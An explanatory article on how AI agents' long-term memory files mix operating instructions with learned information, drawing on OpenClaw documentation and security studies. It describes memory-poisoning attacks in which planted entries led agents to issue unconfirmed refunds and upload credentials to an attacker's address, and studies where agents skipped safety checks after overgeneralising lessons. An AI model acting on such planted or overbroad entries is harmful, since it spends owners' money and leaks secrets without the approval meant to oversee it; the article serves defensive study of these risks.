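# Separating instructions from learned information in AI agent memory

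## How an agent's memory comes to steer its behaviour

An AI agent is a computer program in which a large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, decides what to do next and then does it through other software. *ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026), a scheme for classifying such programs, defines an agent as one that keeps information from one interaction to the next, makes multi-step plans, calls outside tools and services to carry them out, and acts without a person approving every step. A chatbot that only answers questions has no such tools and keeps no information between interactions. An agent may read its owner's email, run commands on their computer and issue refunds from their payment account.

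The language model inside an agent does not normally change as people use it. The agent's long-term memory is text that the surrounding software saves outside the model and adds to the model's input in later sessions. Some of this text directs the agent's conduct, such as a rule against deleting files without asking, and some records what the agent has learned, such as the address of a server. Both kinds reach the model as ordinary sentences, and an outsider who gets one sentence into memory may change what the agent does for weeks.

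### What the model reads

Each time the model runs, it receives one block of text, called the context, and produces a continuation. *Context*, a documentation page for the widely used open-source agent OpenClaw, defines the context as everything the software sends to the model for a run. The context window is the maximum size of the context, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words).

The system prompt comes first in the context. It holds the developer's and operator's rules, descriptions of the available tools, and background about the setting. The user's messages and the model's earlier replies follow. As the agent works, the software adds tool output, such as the text of a web page the agent has opened or the result of a command. Memory can enter the context as part of the system prompt or as the output of a search tool. The model then either answers or requests a tool. If it requests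 a tool, the software runs it, appends the result and calls the model again, and the loop continues until the model gives a final answer.

Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, describe the result as a single flattened sequence of tokens with no structural distinction between instructions and data. They add that once the window holds text from several sources, the model cannot reliably identify the source of a given passage. This is slightly overstated, because software does mark where each part begins, and developers train models to give the system prompt priority over tool output. But that priority is only a learned tendency, and nothing in the way a model reads text prevents a sentence on a web page from working as an instruction.

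### Write, store, retrieve, act

Dash and colleagues define a memory system as a triple (*S*, *W*, *R*). *S* is the store, the text that survives when a session ends. *W* is the write function, which takes the current context and produces an update to the store. *R* is the retrieval function, which takes a query and returns a subset of the stored entries.

Suppose a user types "Remember that I prefer TypeScript", the example in OpenClaw's *Memory overview*. The agent uses a file-editing tool to add a line to a file (*W*). The session ends and the context disappears, but the file stays on disk (*S*). Three days later the user opens a new session and asks for a small script without naming a language. The software loads the file, or the agent searches it (*R*), and the line enters the new context. The model writes the script in TypeScript. The agent can then write further notes based on what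 happens in that session.

The input to *W* matters a good deal for security because it is the whole context, including whatever web pages, emails and documents the agent has read that day. Any of this material can shape a write, not just the user's request.

Many memory writes happen without a request. When a conversation is about to outgrow the context window, the software replaces the older part with a summary, which engineers call compaction. Just before this, OpenClaw runs a silent turn in which the agent saves anything important to a daily note. A scheduled background process, which the project calls "dreaming", later goes through the notes. Fixed rules rank them, partly by how often and in how many different searches they have proved relevant, and a model then decides which entries to merge and which to retire. Rewriting past interactions into shorter entries like this is called consolidation.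 It keeps memory small, but it also puts entries into the model's own words, so a reader cannot tell who made the original statement unless the software keeps a separate record.

### The files of one agent

The Austrian developer Peter Steinberger released OpenClaw in November 2025 under the name Clawdbot. Li and colleagues report that it had more than 360,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub by late April 2026. OpenClaw runs on the owner's machine, and people talk to it through messaging apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram. Its memory is easy to study because it consists mostly of plain text files in one folder, the workspace. OpenClaw's *Agent workspace* describes what each file is for, and the default templates cover who edits it.

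| File | Contents | How it reaches the model | Agent's editing role in the default templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOUL.md | Persona, tone and boundaries | Loads every session | May revise it, and should tell the user |
| AGENTS.md | Operating rules, including how to use memory | Loads every session | Updates it after learning a lesson |
| USER.md | The owner's preferences and profile, worded as directives | Loads at session start, subject to a check on origin | Keeps it current |
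| MEMORY.md | Lasting facts and decisions | Loads at the start of private sessions, subject to the same check | Edits it freely in private sessions |
| Daily notes | Running log of work and observations | Mostly through search | Adds to them during work |
| Skills | Procedures for particular tasks, sometimes with scripts | A list loads; the agent opens a full skill when it needs one | Updates the relevant skill after learning a lesson |

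The project's own documentation is inconsistent about the last column. A table of trust levels in OpenClaw's *Memory architecture* puts AGENTS.md in the top tier and lists its permitted writers as "Human only". But OpenClaw's *AGENTS.md template*, the starting text for that file, includes the line "Learned a lesson: update `AGENTS.md` or the relevant skill" and invites the agent to add rules as it finds out what works. OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template* goes further, telling the agent that the persona file "is yours to evolve". The inconsistency is milder for MEMORY.md. The architecture page makes dreaming its one primary writer, while the AGENTS.md template lets the agent edit the file whenever it is talking privately with its owner.

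The templates are probably the better guide to what happens, since they are the text the model reads. Nothing seems to enforce the "Human only" label by default, either. According to OpenClaw's *Memory provenance and deletion*, a session can edit MEMORY.md, USER.md or any other workspace file if its tools permit, and an operator who wants to prevent this has to restrict the file and shell tools. So a default agent with ordinary file access can rewrite every file in the table, including its own rules.

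USER.md mixes instructions with learned information. While running, the agent fills the file with what it learns about its owner, and the template requires it to phrase each entry as a command beginning with a word such as "Always" or "Never".

### Two ways of bringing memory back

Hermes, an agent from Nous Research, puts its memory straight into the system prompt. Nous Research's *Persistent Memory* describes how the software takes a snapshot of two small files at the start of each session: the agent's own notes, limited to 2,200 characters, and a profile of the user, limited to 1,375. The agent can change the files at any time through a memory tool, but the snapshot stays frozen. Nous Research's *Which File Does What?* explains that a note saved halfway through a session therefore enters the system prompt only from the next session. Nous Research's *Prompt assembly* puts the persona first,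 then project rules from files such as AGENTS.md, and then the list of skills and the two memory files, so what the agent has learned appears a few paragraphs after its rules in the same prompt.

The alternative is to leave memory on disk until the agent looks for it. OpenClaw handles most of its daily notes this way. The agent calls a search tool with a query, and the tool matches notes by meaning and keyword and returns the results as tool output.

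Where a memory entry is placed affects how much it influences the agent. An entry in the system prompt is present in every session, whatever the topic, while an entry on disk has no effect until the agent runs a search that matches it. Operators also put their rules in the system prompt, and models learn in training to defer to what they find there, so a memory entry placed among those rules gains some of their authority, perhaps without anyone intending it. Search results carry less authority. OpenClaw wraps results from outside sources in a warning that they are untrusted and, as a deliberate security measure, does not automatically load daily notes on ordinary turns.

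Being in the system prompt does not always give an entry more influence than one the agent fetches, though its advantage in reach is much more certain. OpenClaw cites a benchmark called PrefEval, in which models stopped applying a preference after a handful of turns when it was merely present somewhere in the context, but followed it again when it was restated close to the question. An entry at the top of a long session can therefore lose influence, while one the agent has just fetched sits right beside the question. OpenClaw uses this effect by letting entries in MEMORY.md and USER.md carry trigger phrases. When a new message strongly matches those phrases, the software inserts up to three of the entries next to it.

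Keeping rules and notes in separate files does not determine how much weight the model gives each, either. Claude Code, a coding agent from Anthropic, keeps the user's instructions in one set of files and its own notes in another. Both load at the start of every conversation, and the model treats both as context rather than enforced configuration.

### How OpenClaw loads MEMORY.md now

Published accounts of OpenClaw differ on which files load automatically, partly because the software has changed. In *Your Agent, Their Asset*, a security study of versions from early 2026, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026) write that all persistent files load into the context at the start of every session. This matches the documentation of the time for MEMORY.md, which OpenClaw's *System prompt* page listed in May 2026 among the files that the software inserts on every turn. The claim was too broad for skills,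 because only the list of skills loaded automatically. The project's own pages added to the confusion. In *docs*, an earlier correction to the *System prompt* page, Afzal noted that the page had left MEMORY.md off its list and that users had concluded the file loaded only on demand. The *Context* page still omitted the file in May.

Current versions of OpenClaw load MEMORY.md and USER.md automatically only if its records of their origin, meaning the channel through which their content first arrived, mark them as eligible. If the records mark a file as untrusted, the software leaves it out of the automatic context and logs a warning, though the agent can still open the file with its memory tools. The May page does not mention this check. Related controls, for keeping chosen sources out of memory and for deleting what came from them, date from a decision of 25 August 2026 that OpenClaw's *Memory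 provenance plan* (2026) records. Attack results from the spring therefore describe a more permissive design and do not measure the current one. The check controls only whether a file loads automatically, so the agent can still write to the file.

### Prompt injection and memory poisoning

Prompt injection means placing instructions in content that an agent reads, so that the agent follows them as if they came from its user. An email might include an instruction for any AI assistant to forward the inbox to a certain address. Li and colleagues consider the danger greatest when an agent has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can act on outside services. Someone with no right to command the agent can then use all of its permissions.

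In memory poisoning, an attacker causes the agent to store content that serves the attacker in later sessions. The content can come from a web page, an email or a document that the agent later summarises. Dash and colleagues note that an ordinary prompt injection must be present in the context every time, whereas poisoning needs only one successful write. The attacker can therefore be inactive by the time the agent acts on the stored content.

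An attack that persists in memory has more steps that can fail than a one-off injection. The agent must write an entry, the entry must contain what the attacker wanted, and a later session must retrieve it and act on it. Let *w* be the chance that an attempt leaves the attacker's content in memory, and *a* the chance that the stored entry changes the agent's behaviour in any one relevant session. Over *n* such sessions, a single attempt compromises *w* × *a* × *n* sessions on average. With *w* at 50%, *a* at 20% and *n* at 30, that is three sessions, whereas a one-off injection that always succeeded would compromise one. This calculation assumes that nobody removes the entry in the meantime, though removing it from a plain text file is easy once somebody thinks to look.

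Wang and colleagues measured both steps on a live OpenClaw installation with working Gmail and Stripe accounts, using four models from three major providers. They planted content in one session and, in nearly all their attack types, sent the request meant to trigger the harm in a separate one. They counted an attack as a success only if the agent carried out the harmful action without stopping to ask. With no poisoning, the requests led to harm in 24.6% of cases on average. That figure rose to 74.4% when they poisoned the agent's knowledge (mainly MEMORY.md), 64.3% when they poisoned the files for persona, rules and user profile, and 68.3% when they used malicious skills.

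Getting content stored in memory was easier than getting the agent to act on it. The models accepted between 87.5% and 100% of the attempted writes to the agent's knowledge. Stored entries led to the harmful action in 60% of cases with the most resistant model, Claude Opus 4.6, and in 89.2% with the least resistant, Claude Sonnet 4.5. The test software delivered its prompts over Telegram, the kind of channel an owner uses, so the acceptance rates show how readily an agent records what it receives there. They are weaker evidence about a stranger who can reach the agent only through a web page. The rates of harmful action do not depend on the route, because the researchers forced the entries into memory before measuring them. Some of the entries were false records of a business habit rather than orders, and they made an unauthorised financial operation look routine.

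## What separates an instruction from learned information

A false note that a business always handles its refunds in a certain way contains no command, but entries like it changed what agents did in the experiments by Wang and colleagues. Anyone who wants to treat instructions differently from learned information has to decide which of the two such a note is. This is harder than it looks, partly because the usual way of separating them treats two distinctions as one.

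### Who wrote it and what it does

The text an agent uses can be divided by author or by function. By author, the division is between text that a developer, operator or owner sets before the agent runs (design time) and text that the agent writes to its memory while running (runtime). By function, it is between text that directs the agent and text that describes the world, the user or the past.

*Memory Poisoning* (Rav, 2026), a security officer's account of reviewing a support-ticket agent, treats two contrasts as the same. The first is between design-time instructions and behaviour that an agent picks up at runtime, and the second is between "facts the agent learns" and "instructions the agent follows". These contrasts differ when an agent learns an instruction, as in Rav's example of an agent that stores "Always escalate billing disputes immediately" and then follows it over the company's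 documented policy.

Crossing the two distinctions gives four combinations.

| | Directs | Describes |
|---|---|---|
| **Design time** | An operator's rule that refunds need confirmation | An owner's list of server names, typed into a settings file before the first session |
| **Runtime** | An agent's note to run the tests before deploying software | An agent's note that a server restarts at 02:00 |

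Operating instructions are in the upper left cell, learned information is in the lower row, and behavioural guidance covers the left column. Most of the security problem comes from text in the lower left cell, which is both learned and directive.

The time an entry was written does not always show who was behind it. An owner may type "from now on, ask me before deleting anything" in the middle of a session, and the agent then writes the rule to memory. The entry counts as learned information because it was written at runtime, but it came from someone with every right to command the agent. *Memory as Middleware for Self-Improving AI Agents* (Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary IBM report, lists four kinds of writer: the agent, its user, other agents, and an organisation that publishes policies into a shared memory. A runtime entry can therefore come from an entirely trustworthy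 source or from one the owner has never heard of.

### Six sample entries

Suppose a small company has an agent that issues refunds and deploys software. Its files contain these six entries.

| Name | Text | How it got there |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation rule | "Refunds need confirmation from the owner." | The operator wrote it before the agent first ran |
| Length preference | "The user prefers short answers." | The agent noted it after the user complained about a long reply |
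| Restart time | "The staging server restarts at 02:00." | The agent read it in a log |
| Refund habit | "Refund batches are normally processed without confirmation." | The agent saved it from a message about past refunds |
| Testing lesson | "Run the tests before deploying, because skipping them failed twice." | The agent wrote it after two failed deployments |
| Backup address | "The backup address is X." | The agent saved it to the owner's profile from a message |

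A staging server is a copy of a system where developers test changes before release. The refund habit and the backup address follow the pattern of entries that Wang and colleagues planted in OpenClaw. The refund habit also contradicts the confirmation rule, although neither sentence mentions the other.

### Categories from psychology

Most writing on agent memory borrows its categories from the study of human memory. The survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu et al., 2025) traces them to the psychologists Endel Tulving and Larry Squire. Episodic memory holds events a person has lived through, with their time and place. Semantic memory holds general knowledge, separate from the occasion when the person learned it. Both are declarative, meaning people can consciously recall their contents. Procedural memory holds skills and habits. *K^2-Agent* (2026), which applies the division to agents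 that operate phones, gives riding a bicycle as an example and notes that such skills are hard to put into words.

On a strict reading, all six entries are declarative because each is a sentence. Researchers who apply the categories to agents usually sort by subject matter instead. *TTSE* (2026), a framework for agents that learn from experience, uses the psychologist John Anderson's version, in which declarative knowledge is about what the world is and procedural knowledge is about how to do things. Under this version, the restart time is declarative and at least the first half of the testing lesson is procedural.

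The older programs from which language agents inherited this division gave it a firmer basis. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers, Yao et al., 2023) describes Soar, a program whose procedural memory was a set of productions, each pairing a condition with an action. A thermostat built this way might have the production "if the temperature is below 70°F and the furnace is off, turn on the furnace". Soar compared the conditions with the current situation and carried out the action of the best match. It kept facts in a separate semantic store, and only productions could trigger an action. A language agent has no such mechanism between its memory and its decisions, so an entry's label does not limit how the entry can affect those decisions.

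Sumers and colleagues keep the old division as far as they can. They restrict procedural memory to the model's internal parameters and the agent's code, and they count prompt templates as code. A learned rule can therefore be semantic or procedural, depending on where it is stored. They classify an agent's written reflections on a failed attempt, such as "there is no dishwasher in kitchen", as semantic memory, but they treat a learned change to the prompt template as procedural. The testing lesson would be semantic in a searchable notes file and arguably procedural in AGENTS.md, which loads into every session. The classification matters because they consider writing to procedural memory significantly riskier.

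*Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) places learned rules in semantic memory. In Du's example, a support agent handles hundreds of returns and condenses them into the rule that customers who received damaged items within seven days are eligible for express replacement. Only the scripts for carrying out a return count as procedural memory. The past cases show what the agent did, but "eligible" means that customers are entitled to a replacement. The example doesn't address this change from a practice to a policy, which the agent may have made without the agreement of anyone in charge of returns. Du does warn that this kind of consolidation is fragile and hard to validate.

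Leung, Shen and Ye (2026), in *Procedural Memory for Language Agents*, take the other view. In their division, semantic memory covers "what is true", episodic memory "what was done" and procedural memory "how". They class workflows that an agent extracts from its own records as procedural, because workflows are meant to guide action. They also call such workflows boundary cases and the three-way division an idealisation.

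*PlugMem* (2026), a memory module for agents, avoids the choice by having a model extract both factual propositions and pairs of intents and prescriptions from the same experience. The testing lesson would become a proposition that two deployments without tests failed, and a prescription to run the tests when the intent is to deploy. This is probably the cleanest treatment of a mixed entry, though it relies on the model to split the entry correctly.

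### Other ways of sorting memory

Dash and colleagues divide long-term memory into factual, experience and procedural memory. Factual memory holds knowledge about the user or the environment, including preferences and policies. Experience memory records past actions and their outcomes, and procedural memory holds sequences of steps that the agent loads and follows. They cite Hu and colleagues for this division, but that survey's main categories are factual, experiential and working memory (the scratchpad for the current task), with procedural knowledge inside experiential memory. Within experiential memory, Hu and colleagues call a learned rule an insight, meaning a small decision rule or heuristic that an agent draws from earlier attempts. In Dash and colleagues' scheme, the testing lesson belongs to experience memory while it remains a note about what failed, and becomes procedural if the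 agent works it into a skill.

Dash and colleagues add that procedural memory, unlike the other two kinds, directly governs execution. Some of their own material is evidence against this. They count policies as factual, yet a refund policy governs refunds. They also describe attacks in which the attacker plants plain statements of fact with no command in them, and others in which the attacker plants a false record of a successful past task, which the agent then imitates.

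Systems also differ in how they label these memories. *Remember When It Matters* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a helper from Meta that watches another agent work and reminds it of things it has forgotten. The helper files task requirements as knowledge, and failed attempts and their fixes as procedural memory. Under this scheme, the confirmation rule would be knowledge, and the testing lesson would be procedural memory because of its descriptive second half. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also sorts memories by whom they serve, placing preferences and constraints on the user's side and learned heuristics and skills on the agent's.

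*Agentic Memory Management Is the Next Frontier of Information Retrieval* (2026) divides memory into constants (facts), skills, and operators that modify skills. For a task *x*, the agent selects a skill *f*, changes it with an applicable operator *h*, and applies the result using the relevant facts *c*, which one could write as *h*(*f*)(*x*, *c*). This scheme at least offers a plausible category for preferences. The length preference behaves like an operator because it changes how the agent performs any task that involves writing.

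Wang and colleagues sort OpenClaw's memory into three categories by file. Skills are capability, or what the agent can do. SOUL.md, IDENTITY.md, USER.md and AGENTS.md are identity, which includes who the agent is and how it behaves. MEMORY.md is knowledge. This scheme is practical because anyone can see which file an entry is in. But a learned rule fits all three categories, since OpenClaw's template allows lessons to be saved in AGENTS.md, a skill or MEMORY.md.

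### Grammatical mood

None of these schemes determines whether a given entry is an instruction, so it makes sense to test the entries directly. The simplest criterion is whether an entry is in the imperative, the grammatical form of a command. Only the testing lesson meets it out of the six entries. The criterion misses the confirmation rule, which everyone would call an instruction, because the rule is written as a statement. The operator could have written "ask before issuing refunds" without changing the rule.

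An entry's grammatical mood also changes when software or a model rewrites it. OpenClaw stores preferences as commands, so "the user prefers short answers" becomes "Prefer short answers" in USER.md. Conversely, Jayaram and colleagues treat a preference worded as a command as a semantic fact, using "always target Java 11" as an example of a fact that a busy memory can lose.

Wording seems to affect how reliably an agent complies. Vahdat and Vaezipoor (2026) tested this in *Decision Context* with 71 scenarios for financial-analyst and customer-support agents. In each scenario, the agent's memory system processes a record of corrections to the agent's work on one company, and the test measures whether the agent applies them to another. With no memory, the average compliance score was 10%. A system that retrieved raw pieces of old sessions reached 55%. One that compiled the corrections into short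 imperative rules, and supplied each rule at the step where it applied, reached 95%. An intermediate system gave the model both compiled rules about tool use and raw corrections, and the agent followed the rules reliably but often ignored the corrections.

This is weaker evidence about grammar than it first appears, because the best system differed from the simplest in timing, placement and conflict handling as well as wording, and Vahdat and Vaezipoor acknowledge that they did not isolate these effects. In the intermediate system, the compiled rules appeared under a heading that labeled them mandatory. Some of the raw corrections were already requests, such as "include the USD symbol next to monetary amounts", so the comparison is partly between a tidy rule and a request buried in an old conversation. Even the raw material raised compliance from 10% to 55%, a large increase for text that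 nobody had worded as a rule.

The pair also tried adding a one-sentence reason to each rule. Compliance stayed flat or fell slightly on every model they tested. They suggest that the model weighs the reason and sometimes overrides the rule. The testing lesson includes such a reason. A benchmark that scores obedience counts an override as a failure, but an owner may be glad when an agent questions a rule whose stated reason no longer holds.

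### Place of storage

An entry's location is easier to check than its wording, but it doesn't reliably separate instructions from learned information. OpenClaw's template for AGENTS.md, which holds agents' rules, also has a section for camera names, server logins and device nicknames. The refund habit would go into MEMORY.md, along with learned facts. Sorting by file would therefore classify the server login as an instruction and the refund habit as information, which is roughly backwards.

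An entry's file also does not show whether the agent classified the entry correctly, because the agent chose the file based on that classification. If the agent mistakes the refund habit for a harmless fact, it files the entry among the facts, and anyone who sorts by file repeats the mistake. In the system that Rav reviewed, an entry's location did not even show how the agent had classified it, because the agent kept user details, past decisions and text from support tickets in a single store.

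If the software limits who can write to a file, the file shows who wrote its contents. A file that only the operator can edit may still contain facts rather than instructions, but an outsider did not put them there through the agent.

### Effect on later action

The remaining criterion is how an agent's behaviour differs with and without an entry. Wang and colleagues in effect ran this comparison. Without the planted refund habit, the agent treated a batch of refunds as a significant financial step and asked for confirmation. With the habit in MEMORY.md, it issued the refunds without asking when someone requested "the usual refund pass". They also planted a web address in USER.md as the owner's backup location, and the agent uploaded login credentials there when somebody asked it to sync them to the backup. By their account, the agent still recognised the credentials as sensitive but took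 the destination as already approved. Under this criterion, both entries work as instructions even though they are worded as descriptions.

Descriptions can also restrain an agent. Wang and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5, with nothing planted in its memory, carried out harmful requests in 26.7% of runs. The rate fell to 13.3% when they added safety rules to AGENTS.md, such as confirming before acting on external systems, and to 8.3% when they instead added facts to MEMORY.md, such as that refunds are irreversible. With 12 scenarios and five runs of each, rules and facts differed by only three runs out of 60, so they worked about equally well. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the advantage that Vahdat and Vaezipoor found for rules. No fact about the world implies that an analyst should write "USD" beside a sum of money, so someone has to state that convention. But an agent that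 already avoids irreversible harm may only need to know that a step is irreversible.

The criterion is too broad, though. If the owner asks for an overnight job on the staging server, the agent will schedule it for 03:00 because of the stored restart time. Without that entry, it might have chosen 02:00. Every entry worth storing changes some action. Jayaram and colleagues accept this and describe what a memory system manages as "behavioral influence". Wu and colleagues likewise want their helper to intervene only when a memory is likely to change the next decision. Both ideas are sensible for building a useful memory, but they don't distinguish the restart time from the refund habit.

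The entries differ in the kind of change they make.

| Entry | Mood | Likely place in OpenClaw | Effect on later action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmation rule | Indicative | AGENTS.md | Adds a check |
| Length preference | Indicative, or imperative once in USER.md | USER.md | Sets the style of every answer |
| Restart time | Indicative | MEMORY.md or daily notes | Helps the agent choose a time |
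| Refund habit | Indicative | MEMORY.md | Removes a check |
| Testing lesson | Imperative, with an indicative reason | AGENTS.md, a skill or MEMORY.md | Adds a step |
| Backup address | Indicative | USER.md | Approves a recipient |

The restart time helps the agent do its task well without changing the task or the agent's permissions. The refund habit changes what the agent believes it may do without being asked. The backup address fills in a detail, as the restart time does, but the agent also treats it as the approval it needs from somebody before sending credentials there.

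The user's preference for short responses is a claim about the user, who can correct it if it is false. It also gives the agent a reason to write briefly, because the agent's job is to serve that user. Hu and colleagues are therefore not mistaken in classing preferences as facts, nor is OpenClaw mistaken in storing them as commands.

### A workable definition

A definition that fits these entries can't depend on their grammar or location. A stored entry works as an instruction if it makes the agent treat some action as required, forbidden or already approved when the agent would otherwise have used its own judgement or asked. It works as information if it changes only what the agent believes about its circumstances, leaving its aims and permissions the same. The same entry can do both. By this definition, the refund habit, the backup address, the confirmation rule and the testing lesson are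 instructions, while the restart time is normally information.

The definition also requires a separate entry for authorship in the record. The confirmation rule and the refund habit both work as instructions, and they contradict each other. Their function doesn't show which one the agent should obey. They differ in that the operator wrote the rule, while the agent picked up the habit from a message.

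A memory's being true does not make it an instruction either. Wang and colleagues point out that trust preferences such as the backup address, unlike fabricated facts, cannot be checked against external logs. The company's payment records could show whether past refunds went out without confirmation. But even if they did, the owner may have approved each batch by telephone, or the sums may have been trivial. An agent that infers "I may do this" from "we usually do this" makes the same inference as Du's returns agent, even though its premise is true.

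Whether an entry will work as an instruction can't be settled from its text alone when it is written, because that also depends on the agent's tools and on what people later ask of it. The backup address is plain information to an agent that cannot send files, or when the owner only wants to know where the backups go. The same sentence becomes an approval when the agent gains an upload tool and someone asks for a sync.

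Some cases stay borderline however the definition is worded, and the largest group is facts about what is normal. If the company's agent also watches for outages, it may dismiss an alarm at 02:00 as routine because the alarm matches the restart time. The restart time then removes a check, just as the refund habit does.

A note can also report a rule. For example, an agent might read in a company handbook that the finance team must approve large refunds, and write that down. The note describes the rule, accurately or not, but binds the agent only if the finance team has authority over it. Rav's classification shows how easily such notes can shift between fact and instruction. Rav lists the "standard escalation path for billing disputes" under semantic memory, as a fact, but treats "Always escalate billing disputes immediately" as a procedure that has displaced company policy. A page titled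 with the first phrase could easily contain the second.

Authorship can also be unclear. If the agent drafts the testing lesson and the owner reads it and decides to keep it, the rule has two authors. It began as learned information, and the system's designer decides whether the owner's approval makes it an operating instruction.

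## What agents gain and risk by writing their own rules

The testing lesson came from two failed deployments. An agent that could not store it would probably skip the tests a third time, unless somebody added the rule to its operating instructions. Developers let agents write behavioural guidance mainly so that they can retain lessons like this one, but a write control that blocks an attacker's rules may block these lessons too.

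### How a learned rule arises

A model writes a rule and a condition for using it, based on either a user's correction or a trace, which is the record of what the agent did on a task and what happened. *Unified Context Evolution for LLM Agents* (2026) includes a prompt for this step. The prompt contains the trace and its outcome, and the model fills in two fields, one for when the rule applies and one for the rule itself. If the task succeeded, the model must pick out the most surprising finding and state it for the general type of task. For the failed deployments, the condition might be "when deploying software" and the rule "run the tests first".

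Jayaram and colleagues' system, altk-evolve, turns traces into guidelines in four steps. A model splits a trace into tasks, then splits each task into subtasks such as logging in to a service. It removes details specific to that occasion, so a named playlist becomes "a target playlist". Finally, the system groups similar subtasks from different traces and merges the advice attached to them. It stores each guideline with its condition, a link to the task it came from, and a count of the successes and failures behind it. One retrieval option gives the agent a fixed core of well-supported guidelines plus those most relevant to the current task.

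Removing details makes a lesson reusable, but the model may remove one that matters. For example, advice about one playlist doesn't help with another until the model removes the playlist's name.

The system that Vahdat and Vaezipoor built handles corrections differently. The software detects them by searching the user's messages for words such as "wrong", "actually" and "instead", and a model judges the unclear cases. A model then turns each chain of related corrections into one imperative rule and chooses a trigger, the point in the original session where knowing the rule would have prevented the mistake. When a later session reaches a similar point, the software adds the rule to the system prompt. If two users have taught the agent contradictory rules, the software uses the rule of whichever user is asking. If neither is asking, it uses the rule supported by the majority of corrections,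 or no rule if there is no majority.

### Measured gains, and whether facts would have been enough

*Real-Time Procedural Learning From Experience for AI Agents* (Bi, Hu and Nasir, 2025) describes PRAXIS, a memory for web-browsing agents that stores examples instead of written rules. Each entry records the state of the web page, the agent's goal and internal state, the action it took, and the resulting page. When the agent reaches a new page, the software finds the most similar stored pages, ranks them by how closely the agent's internal state matches the one recorded with each page, and discards weak matches.

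Three researchers tested PRAXIS with five models on REAL, a benchmark of 112 everyday tasks on copies of 11 websites. Average completion rose by 3.8 percentage points. On tasks that the agent could complete at least once, the average number of steps fell from 25.2 to 20.2, and every model needed fewer steps. The drop in steps is probably the more reliable result. When a task counted as solved if any of five attempts succeeded, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did slightly worse with the memory than without it. The researchers work for the company that makes the agent they tested.

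Jayaram and colleagues tested an agent on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate simulated apps by writing code. The agent learned guidelines on one set of tasks and then attempted another. Its completion rate for single tasks rose by 3.6 percentage points, or six tasks out of 168. AppWorld also groups tasks into scenarios, which count as complete only if every task in them succeeds. Completion of the hardest scenarios rose from 19.1% to 47.6%, but there were only 21 of these, so the increase was from four to ten. The team calls the evaluation preliminary.

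Neither experiment included an agent that stored only facts, so neither shows that the gain required procedures. Vahdat and Vaezipoor did include two such systems, Mem0 and Zep, which scored barely better than no memory. But Mem0 supplied an average of only 25 tokens per query, so the comparison shows little about an agent that has the relevant facts in its context. Many of the benchmark's corrections also set conventions that no fact implies. The same team built both the benchmark and one of the systems tested, and adapted the two rival procedural memories, which scored 34% and 49%.

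A more direct comparison comes from *SimSkill* (2026), which describes an agent for traffic simulation and tests factual and procedural memory separately and together.

| Test | No memory | Facts only | Rules or procedures only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRAXIS (Bi and colleagues), tasks completed | 40.3% | Not tested | 44.1% | Not tested |
| altk-evolve (Jayaram and colleagues), tasks completed | 69.6% | Not tested | 73.2% | Not tested |
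| Decision Context (Vahdat and Vaezipoor), compliance | 10% | 12–15% | 95% | Not tested |
| *SimSkill* with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, tasks solved | 34 | 35 | 37 | 38 |
| *SimSkill* with Qwen3.7-Max, tasks solved | 16 | 19 | 20 | 23 |

In *SimSkill*, facts alone accounted for one of the four extra tasks with DeepSeek and three of the seven with Qwen. For both models, the separate gains from facts and procedures add up exactly to the total, which suggests that neither kind of memory substitutes for the other. But the gains are only a few tasks, so repeating the experiment could easily change the proportions.

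### Rules drawn from a lucky success

A trace shows that a task succeeded but often does not show why. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) simulated 100 rounds of customer service by an agent that remembered its past actions and the ratings they received. They tested its safety every ten rounds, and the results were stable until round 60, when the agent suddenly became much less safe. The logs showed that it had recently granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds earn high ratings. This is one case with an older open model, Qwen2.5-72B, so it illustrates the mechanism but does not show how common it is.

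The same researchers also wrote 40 case histories in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In each, the agent's past actions had earned good feedback, but repeating them in the new case would harm the user or the business. Seven models acted unsafely in 71.8% of cases on average, and never did so without the histories. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro offered a user with a gunshot wound only reassurance and a suggestion to breathe deeply. The researchers designed the histories to invite such mistakes, so 71.8% is not an estimate for ordinary use. The histories contained only actions and feedback, so the models must have inferred the bad rule while reading them.

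*Hippo* (2026), a paper on another memory system, reports a stored lesson that went wrong in a similar way. In one task, the agent had to find the software projects with more than 100 stars to which a user had contributed, and there were none. The resulting lesson was to answer "N/A" if no project passed the threshold. On three related tasks, the agent retrieved this lesson and answered "N/A" although suitable projects existed, and it failed each task in all eight attempts. A later version stored instructions for sorting the projects by stars and checking the counts, and the agent succeeded every time. The developers had made two changes, filtering out lucky successes and hiding the official answer from the model that wrote the lessons, so the improvement can't be attributed to either one alone.

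Asking the agent to review its own rules does not reliably catch such errors. Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Memory from Unstable Growth*, studied "playbooks", lists of lessons that an agent writes after its tasks and reads during later ones. One AppWorld rule told the agent always to give a non-empty answer when it finished a task. Many tasks should be finished without an answer, but the agent gave an answer on 69.0% of those tasks with rules like this in its context and on 37.5% without them. The reviewing model tagged the rule as helpful 123 times and never as harmful. It saw only tasks in which the agent had used the rule, so it could not compare them with tasks done without it.

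### Rules applied outside their scope

A rule can also cause harm when applied outside the situation it was written for. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) had agents do small coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file. When an agent asked for confirmation, the user replied with something like "you don't need to keep asking me", and the agent wrote a note. The researchers then loaded the note into a new session with a high-stakes task, such as sending a $1.2 million payment run to an unverified account.

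Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 acted without the necessary check in under 1% of episodes when they had no memory. When they had their own notes, the rate was 66% to 81% for Sonnet and 35% to 58% for Opus, depending on the task set. The notes even discouraged safety checks that the agent could have run without involving the user.

An agent can overgeneralise a lesson when it writes a memory or when it reads one. A note is too broad if it covers situations in which the history doesn't warrant the lesson. A model judge found this in 93% of 599 notes. One note recorded that the user "Does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions", without limiting this to clean-up chores. A raw transcript covers exactly what happened, so it is no broader than the history warrants, but agents given only transcripts still took unsafe actions in 10% to 60% of episodes because they overgeneralised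 when reading.

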